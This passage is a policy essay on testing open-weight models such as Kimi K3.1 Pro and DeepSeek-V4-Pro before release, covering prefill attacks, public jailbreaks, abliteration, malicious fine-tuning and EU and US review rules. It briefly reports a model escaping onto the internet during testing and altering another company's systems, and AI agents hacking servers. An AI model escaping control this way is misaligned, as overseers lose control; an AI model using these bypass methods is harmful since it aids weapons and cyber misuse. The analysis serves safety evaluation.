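For a fixed $r$, the gap grows as $q$ falls. FAR.AI's figures imply that $q$ is about 0.3% and that $r$ may be as low as 0.6% for this prefill, so the gap is up to 99.1 percentage points. In the study of 50 models, DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of only 42 points with the most effective type of prefill. That smaller gap doesn't make it safer, because DeepSeek-R1 often complied even without a prefill, which left less room for its compliance rate to rise.

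The size of the gap therefore measures how misleading the standard test is, and the prefill rate measures how well the refusals hold.

Moonshot has defended its models by citing high refusal rates, evidence that this gap undermines. The security company Mindgard had used prompts to get past the refusals of two earlier models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* reports Moonshot's response to the BBC, which included an e-mail telling Mindgard that its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations. That may well be true, and K3.1 Pro refuses at a higher rate than almost any other model. But a high refusal rate on plain requests does not refute Mindgard's finding that the refusals can be bypassed.

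In the same exchange, Moonshot said it valued outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that Moonshot was conducting an internal review. Mindgard says it first wrote to Moonshot on 27 July, published its findings on 12 September, and heard from Moonshot only after the BBC asked for comment. All of this concerns the earlier models, not FAR.AI's test.

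### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where a prompt was enough

Six months earlier, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that looked at least as safe as K3.1 Pro on plain requests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused all their requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks.

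| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0% | – | User's message |
| Jailbreak already public | 100% | About 15 minutes | User's message |
| New prompt-based attack | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | User's and system messages |
| Prefilling | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | User's and system messages, start of the reply |

The public jailbreak, written for an older DeepSeek model and shared on social media, worked on the new model without changes. Prefilling took ten times as long and required more control over the conversation, but worked no better. A reviewer learns almost nothing new from a prefill test about whether this model's refusals hold, because a well-known prompt had already defeated them.

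Plain requests alone would not have revealed the problem in either model. Their results would have differed only if the standard test included public jailbreaks, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then have failed without any prefilling.

The significance of the prefill result depends partly on how K3.1 Pro would do in such a test. If prompts alone can get past its refusals, prefilling is one of several ways to do so. Mindgard's success with K2.6 and K3 Swarm makes this plausible, but those are different models, and Moonshot may have fixed the weakness Mindgard used. If K3.1 Pro resists prompts well, only a test that prefills the assistant turn would find the problem.

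The times in the table show how long it took to find an attack, which an attacker only has to do once. Two and a half hours is little time for a developer that is about to publish weights it can't recall, and Moonshot could have tried the same thing in the 12 days between the hosted launch and the release of the weights.

### From willingness to danger

FAR.AI's test shows that K3.1 Pro will help with harmful requests. How useful that help is depends on the model's capabilities, which differ between hacking and biology.

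Refusals may hardly have mattered for hacking. Colville reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks, and that the model did not refuse any of the questions on safety grounds. A US and British government test of Kimi K3, published by NIST, likewise found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. K3.1 Pro's compliance rate was only 0.3% in FAR.AI's test, probably because FAR.AI asked for help with attacks, while benchmark tasks look like ordinary security research. A sensible attacker would ask for help that looks like research, and prefilling would then add little.

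The model's skill is the greater concern, and its score of 81% on Moonshot's own test is high in absolute terms. The score does not show what the model could do to a well-defended company, since the tasks supply the source code and a hint. But criminals use models of this kind. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

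Refusals matter more in biology and chemistry, because the published accounts of Moonshot's filtering describe only the removal of cybersecurity data. K3.1 Pro presumably retains whatever it learned about dangerous biology. Its general scientific ability is close to that of the best closed models from the same period. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, it scored 80.6, compared with 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78.9 for GPT-6 Astra, according to ITHome's table. Neither that score nor FAR.AI's result shows that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Together they make it urgent to find out, because a few lines of text overcame the model's refusals, which were the main safeguard in the weights against such use.

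An attack can also make a model less capable, as happened when prefilling cut short the reasoning of gpt-oss. But in the DeepSeek test, Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That result may not apply to K3.1 Pro, which is a different model attacked with a different text, but it gives no reason to expect that a successful attack will severely weaken a model. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers it obtained about weapons would work.

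To estimate how dangerous K3.1 Pro is in biology, someone would have to run the kind of worst-case tests on it that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Anyone with enough hardware can now do this, but the results can no longer affect the decision to release the model.

### Testing the hosted version and the downloaded one

Moonshot's two-stage launch gave reviewers both a hosted version and a downloadable version to test. Moonshot chooses the hosted version's filters, standing instructions and reasoning settings and can change them at any time, while anyone who runs the downloaded version chooses their own.

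An attack that works on a hosted model should also work on the same weights elsewhere, because someone who runs the model has at least as much control as a customer of the API. FAR.AI carried out all its DeepSeek attacks, including the one with prefilling, through DeepSeek's official API, so the attacks that succeeded should also work on the downloaded weights. But an attack that fails on the hosted version may still work on the weights, because a filter on the company's servers may have stopped it.

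The remedies differ too, since DeepSeek could block both prefilling and the public jailbreak on its API but not in downloaded copies.

Few studies compare the two versions directly. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, and on a third-party host that ran the official weights with reasoning off and without the filter. Both are realistic ways of using the model, but the comparison can't show why the results differ, because the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all change at once. The reasoning setting alone could have a large effect, as it did in the prefilling tests of gpt-oss.

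A controlled comparison would start from the hosted settings and change one thing at a time, using the same requests and judge throughout. Only Moonshot can do this fully, because outsiders cannot switch off the filter on its hosted service. Outsiders can approximate the comparison by running the weights with reasoning on and then off, and by adding their own filter.

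## Official reviews in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get official approval before they publish a model's weights. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models, open or closed, to assess and reduce the risks. The main US federal review is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models. Whether a developer could satisfy either system with chat-template results alone depends on the details of the rules and who checks the answers.

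### Which open-weight models EU law covers

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that use a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of these duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure, even if they publish the weights.

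The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, come to about $2.3\times10^{22}$, more than 400 times below the threshold. A model as large and capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably exceeds it. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its autonomy or its use of tools.

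These duties therefore do not apply to most small open-weight models, including many that researchers have used to study prefilling. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. K3.1 Pro came out too late for that grace period.

The Act gives little detail about testing. The detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

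The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which all publish some open-weight models, among its signatories. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. They have the same legal duties as signatories for any systemic-risk model they place on the EU market, but they can try to show compliance in another way. The Code's tests are therefore least certain to apply to the Chinese developers behind many of the strongest open-weight models.

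### What the Code requires of safeguards

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. The assessment must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The table shows the provisions most relevant to an open-weight release.

| Provision | What signatories must do |
|---|---|
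| Safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Make them robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, given how the company releases the model |
| Tests of safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | Test them more thoroughly the more the case for release depends on them |
| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Use state-of-the-art methods and at least match what relevant attackers could do |
| Access for testers (Appendix 3.4) | Provide the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal activations |
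| Safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Allow for weak elicitation and for safeguards that attackers get around or switch off |
| Report to the EU's AI Office (Measure 7.3) | Compare the risks with safeguards in place with those of the fully elicited model |

None of these provisions mentions prefilling, but together they imply that it should be tested. A company that publishes weights has to expect even the least skilled attackers to use prefilling, so a test without it does not match what attackers can do. Measure 5.1 also tells signatories to take the release method into account, which such a test does not do.

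Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Testing only cleverly written prompts would fall short of that, because it would exclude one of the easiest attacks on a downloaded model. The wording does leave some room for such narrow testing, since a developer could argue that "jailbreaking" usually means a prompt of this kind.

How much prefilling matters under the Code depends on the developer's argument for release. If the developer argues that the model is not dangerous even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss, the case hardly depends on refusals, and Appendix 3.3 allows lighter testing of them. If the model would be dangerous without refusals, the developer has to show that they withstand someone who has the weights. FAR.AI's prefilling result for K3.1 Pro would be very hard to reconcile with that claim. Chat-template results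 are not enough for either argument, because they don't show what the model can do without refusals or how well the refusals hold.

### Where a weak test could still get through

On a fair reading, a signatory could not pass with chat-template results alone. But the Code sets no maximum attack success rate, no list of attacks and no minimum number of tries. Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk and decide whether their models meet them. A company could add only the generic affirmative opening to its tests, report that it had covered prefilling, and miss most of the problem, since that opening was among the least effective in the study of 50 models.

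The reporting rules require the developer to describe how it ran each relevant evaluation and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. An expert at the AI Office could see from these whether the tester had written any of the assistant turn, and could ask for more samples. But five samples are too few to check a success rate. If a judge model had wrongly classified 10% of the answers, five random samples would have a $0.9^5$, or about 59%, chance of including none of its mistakes.

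Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless they search early and cannot find anyone qualified, or the model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". To use the second exception, a signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and that no other known difference materially raises the risk. An open-weight model should rarely qualify by comparison with a closed one, even with identical scores, because users of the closed model cannot remove its safeguards or prefill its replies without the company's permission.

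The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Twelve days passed between K3.1 Pro's hosted launch and the release of its weights, although Moonshot could have started testing earlier. A staged launch also raises a question about timing, because the model is already on the market when the weights come out. Signatories set trigger points for additional testing and can define them by changes in user access. Publishing the weights would be an obvious trigger, but the additional tests can be automated and do not have to meet the standards for a full evaluation.

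Some of the Code's remedies depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a risk proves unacceptable, a signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but these steps don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can't log how people use those copies, although it can watch public forums and collect incident reports. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mainly on the assessment before release and the safety margin.

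### EU enforcement so far

The Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had a staff of only 36.

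The first formal step came within weeks, when more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests for information, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties.

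According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether Moonshot was among them. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because the office can download them and test prefilling without the developer's cooperation.

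No public decision seems to settle whether the office would reject a safety case built on ordinary refusal tests. Until one does, the office might not challenge a developer that relies on such a case, particularly if the developer has not signed the Code and the office has more urgent investigations.

### The US review leaves open models out

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review advanced models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House decided not to publish the text, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the White House briefings.

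Their accounts, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describe a 30-day review by officials from several agencies. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework does not cover open models, and under a separate clause it cannot be read as restricting them after release.

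The developer of an open-weight model therefore doesn't need to pass this review, on chat-template results or any others, and might not even be able to volunteer for it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. It is also unclear from the reports what would happen if a US company hosted a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

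The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that administration officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 9 September, advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, developers and outside experts can't check the reported exclusion or see what tests the government uses for closed models.

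### Whether the exclusion makes sense

The White House has not explained its decision. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. Since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, a safety review might achieve little. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models to give people around the world an alternative to Chinese ones, and a 30-day review would delay their release.

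Another argument is that a voluntary American review could never have covered the Chinese models that worry officials most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer describes the framework as a way for the government and developers to cooperate before release, and restrictions on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight. The administration has considered other ways to restrict their use, including making US companies that host Chinese models accept liability for security breaches.

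This is a good reason to expect little from the framework against Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain leaving out American open-weight models, whose developers could take part. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to test the newer version less rigorously.

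MacCarthy also responds to the point that safeguards can be removed. He writes that people can strip them from closed models too, by fine-tuning those models or training another model on their outputs, and that nobody concludes closed models should have no safeguards. The comparison is rather weak, because a company that hosts a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or ban the customer, and training a copy takes far more effort than writing the first words of a reply.

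A better answer to the same objection is to change what a review measures rather than drop the review. If attackers can easily get past an open model's refusals, a review that only counts refusals is nearly worthless, but a review can instead measure what the model does without them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss before release. Open models need such a test more than closed ones do, because the developer can't take the weights back if a later test goes badly.

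A review also needs consequences, and critics doubt that any government could enforce a ban on weights that people have already copied. MacCarthy replies that most users would download a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers, and that US law can reach the companies that provide these services. His argument is more convincing for K3.1 Pro, which most people would have to run on rented servers, than for the smaller gpt-oss model, which fits on a personal computer. He accepts that hosts outside US jurisdiction would remain a problem, and wants the US and China to work on it together.

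The exclusion could also encourage US developers to release model weights, since doing so would avoid the month of review a closed model could face. Few companies would give up a valuable closed product for that reason alone, but the rule still applies the least scrutiny to releases that are hardest to reverse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exclusion could also help Chinese open-source companies.

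### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements.

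The accord seems to include open-weight models, unlike the August framework. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) apply to every company "training and deploying frontier models" and make no exception for those that publish weights. A frontier model from Meta or Nvidia would presumably be covered whether it was open or closed. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the accord.

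However, the promises fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They can monitor models on their own servers but not copies that other people run elsewhere, so for open-weight models the accord can mostly affect what happens before release.

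A signatory to the US accord could probably keep its promises with chat-template results alone. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work as intended. If a company intends its model to refuse harmful requests in the normal chat format, an auditor could confirm a refusal rate of 99.7% without ever prefilling a reply. A careful auditor would ask what happens when someone else runs the model, but the quoted commitments don't require this.

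Stricter standards may follow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards could specify tests for open-weight releases, but the companies write them themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this self-policing with the government scrutiny that the June order promised.

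### What two governments found in Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model without a formal review. On 23 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had launched K3 a week earlier and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The testers almost certainly used a hosted version, since the weights were not yet public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the hosting arrangements limited which tests the testers could run.

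One test was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The other simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table gives the results. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
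|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was clearly behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. K3 did not achieve full code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. This does not rule out success on similar tasks, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41. The completed network attack shows that K3 could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, although the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

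K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the full ability of the US closed models, the testers switched off the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face. They didn't need an equivalent step for K3. Prefilling K3's responses would probably have added little, because there were few refusals to get past.

UK AISI had seen similar behaviour in other open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task and that a few repeated attempts solved the problem. UK AISI had made no special effort to get the best out of these models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. K3 may also have been underestimated, since testers with only hosted access could not fine-tune it for hacking.

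The two institutes measured what K3 could do, so a good refusal score would not have improved its results. In that respect, their evaluation suited an open-weight release better than a chat-template evaluation would have. But the institutes set no threshold for passing, and Moonshot was free to publish the weights whatever they found. The institutes also tested only hacking, so their evaluation did not cover biological or chemical weapons, where K3's refusals might have mattered more.

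Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* cites other work by CAISI, which found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such a comparison identifies a model with very weak refusals, but it could make a model like K3.1 Pro, which refuses nearly all plain requests, look safer than it is unless the testers add attacks that someone with the weights could use.

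UK AISI had said that it would test K3 in its usual way once the weights were public. On 25 November, its blog still listed no such evaluation, although the institute may have done one privately. By then Moonshot had also published the weights of K3.1 Pro, for which it reported an ExploitBench score of 74.7%. This score and K3's come from different testers and may not be fully comparable. Still, they suggest that in three months Moonshot had gone from less than half the July average of the leading US models to nearly matching it, so the official evaluation of K3 was already a poor guide to K3.1 Pro.

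## Proposals for what a pre-release review should test

Neither the EU nor the US tells developers exactly which attacks to try on a model before publishing its weights. Researchers and AI companies have made their own proposals, most of which recommend testing altered versions of the model as well as the version the developer plans to publish. Prefilling, which doesn't alter the model, gets much less attention.

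### Testing altered versions of a model

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can't fully assess the risks of an open-weight model without tampering with it themselves. Tampering includes fine-tuning, editing the weights, changing the activations while the model runs, and pruning (removing parts of the model). Tests of only the unaltered model may miss harm that an altered model could do. They also give developers a reason to build superficial safeguards, because a thin layer of refusals is enough to do well on them.

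Casper and colleagues checked how many developers report such tests. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tampering tests. None mentioned a staged release or training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done more than they documented, but a reviewer can't rely on unreported tests.

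A larger and more recent survey found much the same. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and do not account for the additional risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for those risks, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

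Nobody knows which tests are enough. Casper and colleagues point out that trying every attack with every setting would take too much computing. Safety can also weaken when people merge two models or quantise one, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and people often do either for harmless reasons.

Tse and colleagues narrow the problem by dividing those who might misuse the model into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools; skilled developers with one machine; professional teams; and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. Because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, a review has to consider what the most capable attackers could do.

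Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and ready for full release, only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the model itself and for the altered versions people are likely to make. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. They also think the limit on dangerous capability should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't add protection later.

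Under their framework, a model gets the most intensive review when it exceeds the best closed models and a simpler one when it is well behind them. This saves effort, but it sets no absolute limit, and neither does Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with closed models.

Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of intervention that worst-case tests should cover, from fine-tuning to inserting hidden behaviour. The list does not include prefilling, which even the least skilled group could do. A developer could therefore follow the list exactly without testing prefilling.

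At least one developer already tests an altered model before deciding whether to release the original. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes manual tests of every release candidate for a Swiss open-weight model. For subjects such as weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse, testers examine an abliterated copy alongside the normal one to check for dangerous abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. They also talk to the normal version over several conversations while pretending to have a harmless interest. The head of safety and security then recommends for or against release.

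### Widening access in stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, covers when to publish the weights as well as what to test. The company suggests starting with a small group of users who can only send requests to a hosted model. The developer then opens the hosted model to the public while monitoring its use, and may eventually publish the weights but doesn't have to. At each step, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports.

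Different groups would get different kinds of access during the process. Organisations that defend computer systems could use the model early to find and fix weaknesses, and approved safety researchers could study its weights and activations. A hosted fine-tuning service would let customers train the model without downloading it, so the company could still monitor them and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service and so has a commercial interest in this step, but hosting a model does give a company more control than releasing its weights.

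Thinking Machines ran internal tests on its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, so OpenAI is no longer the only developer to report malicious fine-tuning before a release. However, Thinking Machines describes training only for compliance, while OpenAI also gave gpt-oss additional training in biology and hacking. The Thinking Machines test therefore probably shows more about what the models can already do without refusals than about what abilities a skilled attacker could add.

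Thinking Machines states that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release. It published the weights because the fine-tuned versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. That standard compares the model with competitors and sets no absolute limit on danger. The company admits it has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it. Until it does, a staged release can become a delay with a fixed end date, like Moonshot's 12-day wait before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro.

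### The companies' case against restrictions

Many companies fear that safety reviews will lead to bans on open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, CBS News later reported more than 70, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which signed later.

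The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue against prohibition. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that open models let many teams look for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

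A recent incident supports the point about defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. The safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

Three days after the letter, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that the company had never supported a ban on open-weight models. He agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks, for example, that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions case by case.

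Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and many signatories sell chips or hosting or build products on open weights. The two sides are closer on testing than on bans. The letter calls for rigorous evaluation and for testers who deliberately attack models, which would make up most of a pre-release review.

They differ more on when evidence justifies holding a model back. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for a hosted model, which the company can change once harm appears, but it is a poor rule for weights that nobody can recall. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it, and would make openness depend on safety shown beforehand. The defenders' argument is still a good reason not to set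 the limit too low, especially in cybersecurity, where withholding a model also has a downside.

### Whether prefill tests are redundant

Another objection, specific to prefill tests, is that measuring how well a model's refusals survive a prefill may seem pointless if anyone can remove those refusals in minutes.

Abliteration has become easy, and a free program called Heretic automates it. In a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, journalists used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By his count, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads.

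WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one person can download a model many times. The 13 million downloads also average only about 3,700 per model. But the figures show that altered copies are easy to find.

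How people use the models is much less clear, because they run on private computers. WXXI News gives some examples, including a user on a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. There are also legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Weidmann compares the models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding which questions people may ask.

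The objection is largely right about worst-case capability, which reviewers can measure better with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But testing only the abliterated gpt-oss might have underestimated the model, since a judge model usually rated the prefilled answers as more detailed than the abliterated model's.

Prefill tests also take little effort, because they use the same requests and judges as a chat-template evaluation and require no training. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers how to weigh what an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes, and a prefill test does well on that measure. FAR.AI needed only about two and a half hours to find an effective prefill for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing all 23 types from the study of 50 models takes more computing, but a reviewer can start with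 a few and stop once one gets past the model's refusals.

Customers of a host that allows prefilling can prefill a model but can't abliterate it. This matters most for very large models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the review finds that prefilling often gets past a model's refusals, the publisher has reason to warn hosts, and hosts have reason to switch the feature off.

Prefill tests are also useful for exposing unsupported safety claims because they use the exact weights that the developer published. If a developer advertises a 99.7% refusal rate and someone shows that an abliterated copy refuses nothing, the developer can object that the copy is no longer its model. It can't make that objection to a prefill test, and would have to say that its figure applies only when the model writes the whole response.

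One common argument for measuring refusals is weaker now that so many altered copies of models are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. That is probably still true, but these users can download a copy with the safeguards already removed, so refusals in the original weights mainly stop people who don't look for one.

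A prefill test can show that a model's refusals are not robust, but a good result does not show that the weights are safe to publish. Reviewers who treat a good result as sufficient for release would repeat the mistake made with chat-template evaluation, using a slightly harder test.

### A hypothetical review

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to publish the weights of a large model, and reviewers test it with 200 specialist biology requests that serve as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The model has learned to refuse them, and the reviewers have a checked answer to each. They try every request ten times in each test. If at least one reply attempts a real answer, they pick one such reply at random and have experts mark it. They pick at random because an attacker without expertise couldn't tell which answer was best.

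Before testing, the developer and reviewers agree that nobody should be able to get useful answers to more than 50% of the requests.

| Test | Requests answered | Share of marked answers that are useful | Useful answers to all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |
| Weak prefill (generic opening) | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Strong prefills (ten types, one try each) | 95% | 40% | 38% |
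| Abliteration | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Malicious fine-tuning | 100% | 65% | 65% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. In the chat-template test, the model answers only the four mildest requests and gets three right. In this example, strong prefills get more answers than abliteration but fewer useful ones, because they cut the model's reasoning short. Judged by attack success rate alone, prefilling would look more dangerous than abliteration.

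Each row can support a different decision:

| Test | Decision it can support |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Offer the model through an app or API that blocks prefilling, if it also resists known jailbreaks |
| Weak prefill | Withdraw any claim that the refusals survive prefilling |
| Strong prefills | Reject a case for publication that relies on refusals, and block prefilling on hosted versions |
| Abliteration | Withhold the weights if the result is clearly above the limit, or continue to fine-tuning if it is not |
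| Malicious fine-tuning | Withhold the weights if the result is above the limit, or consider publishing them if it is well below |

The first four results are all below the limit, so reviewers who stopped at abliteration might have approved publication. Even that result is less reassuring than it looks. With $n$ requests and a useful-answer rate of $u$, the sampling error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}}$$

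A rate of 45% measured on 200 requests has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be slightly above 50%. The fine-tuning result of 65% is clearly over the limit, so the developer should not publish the weights.

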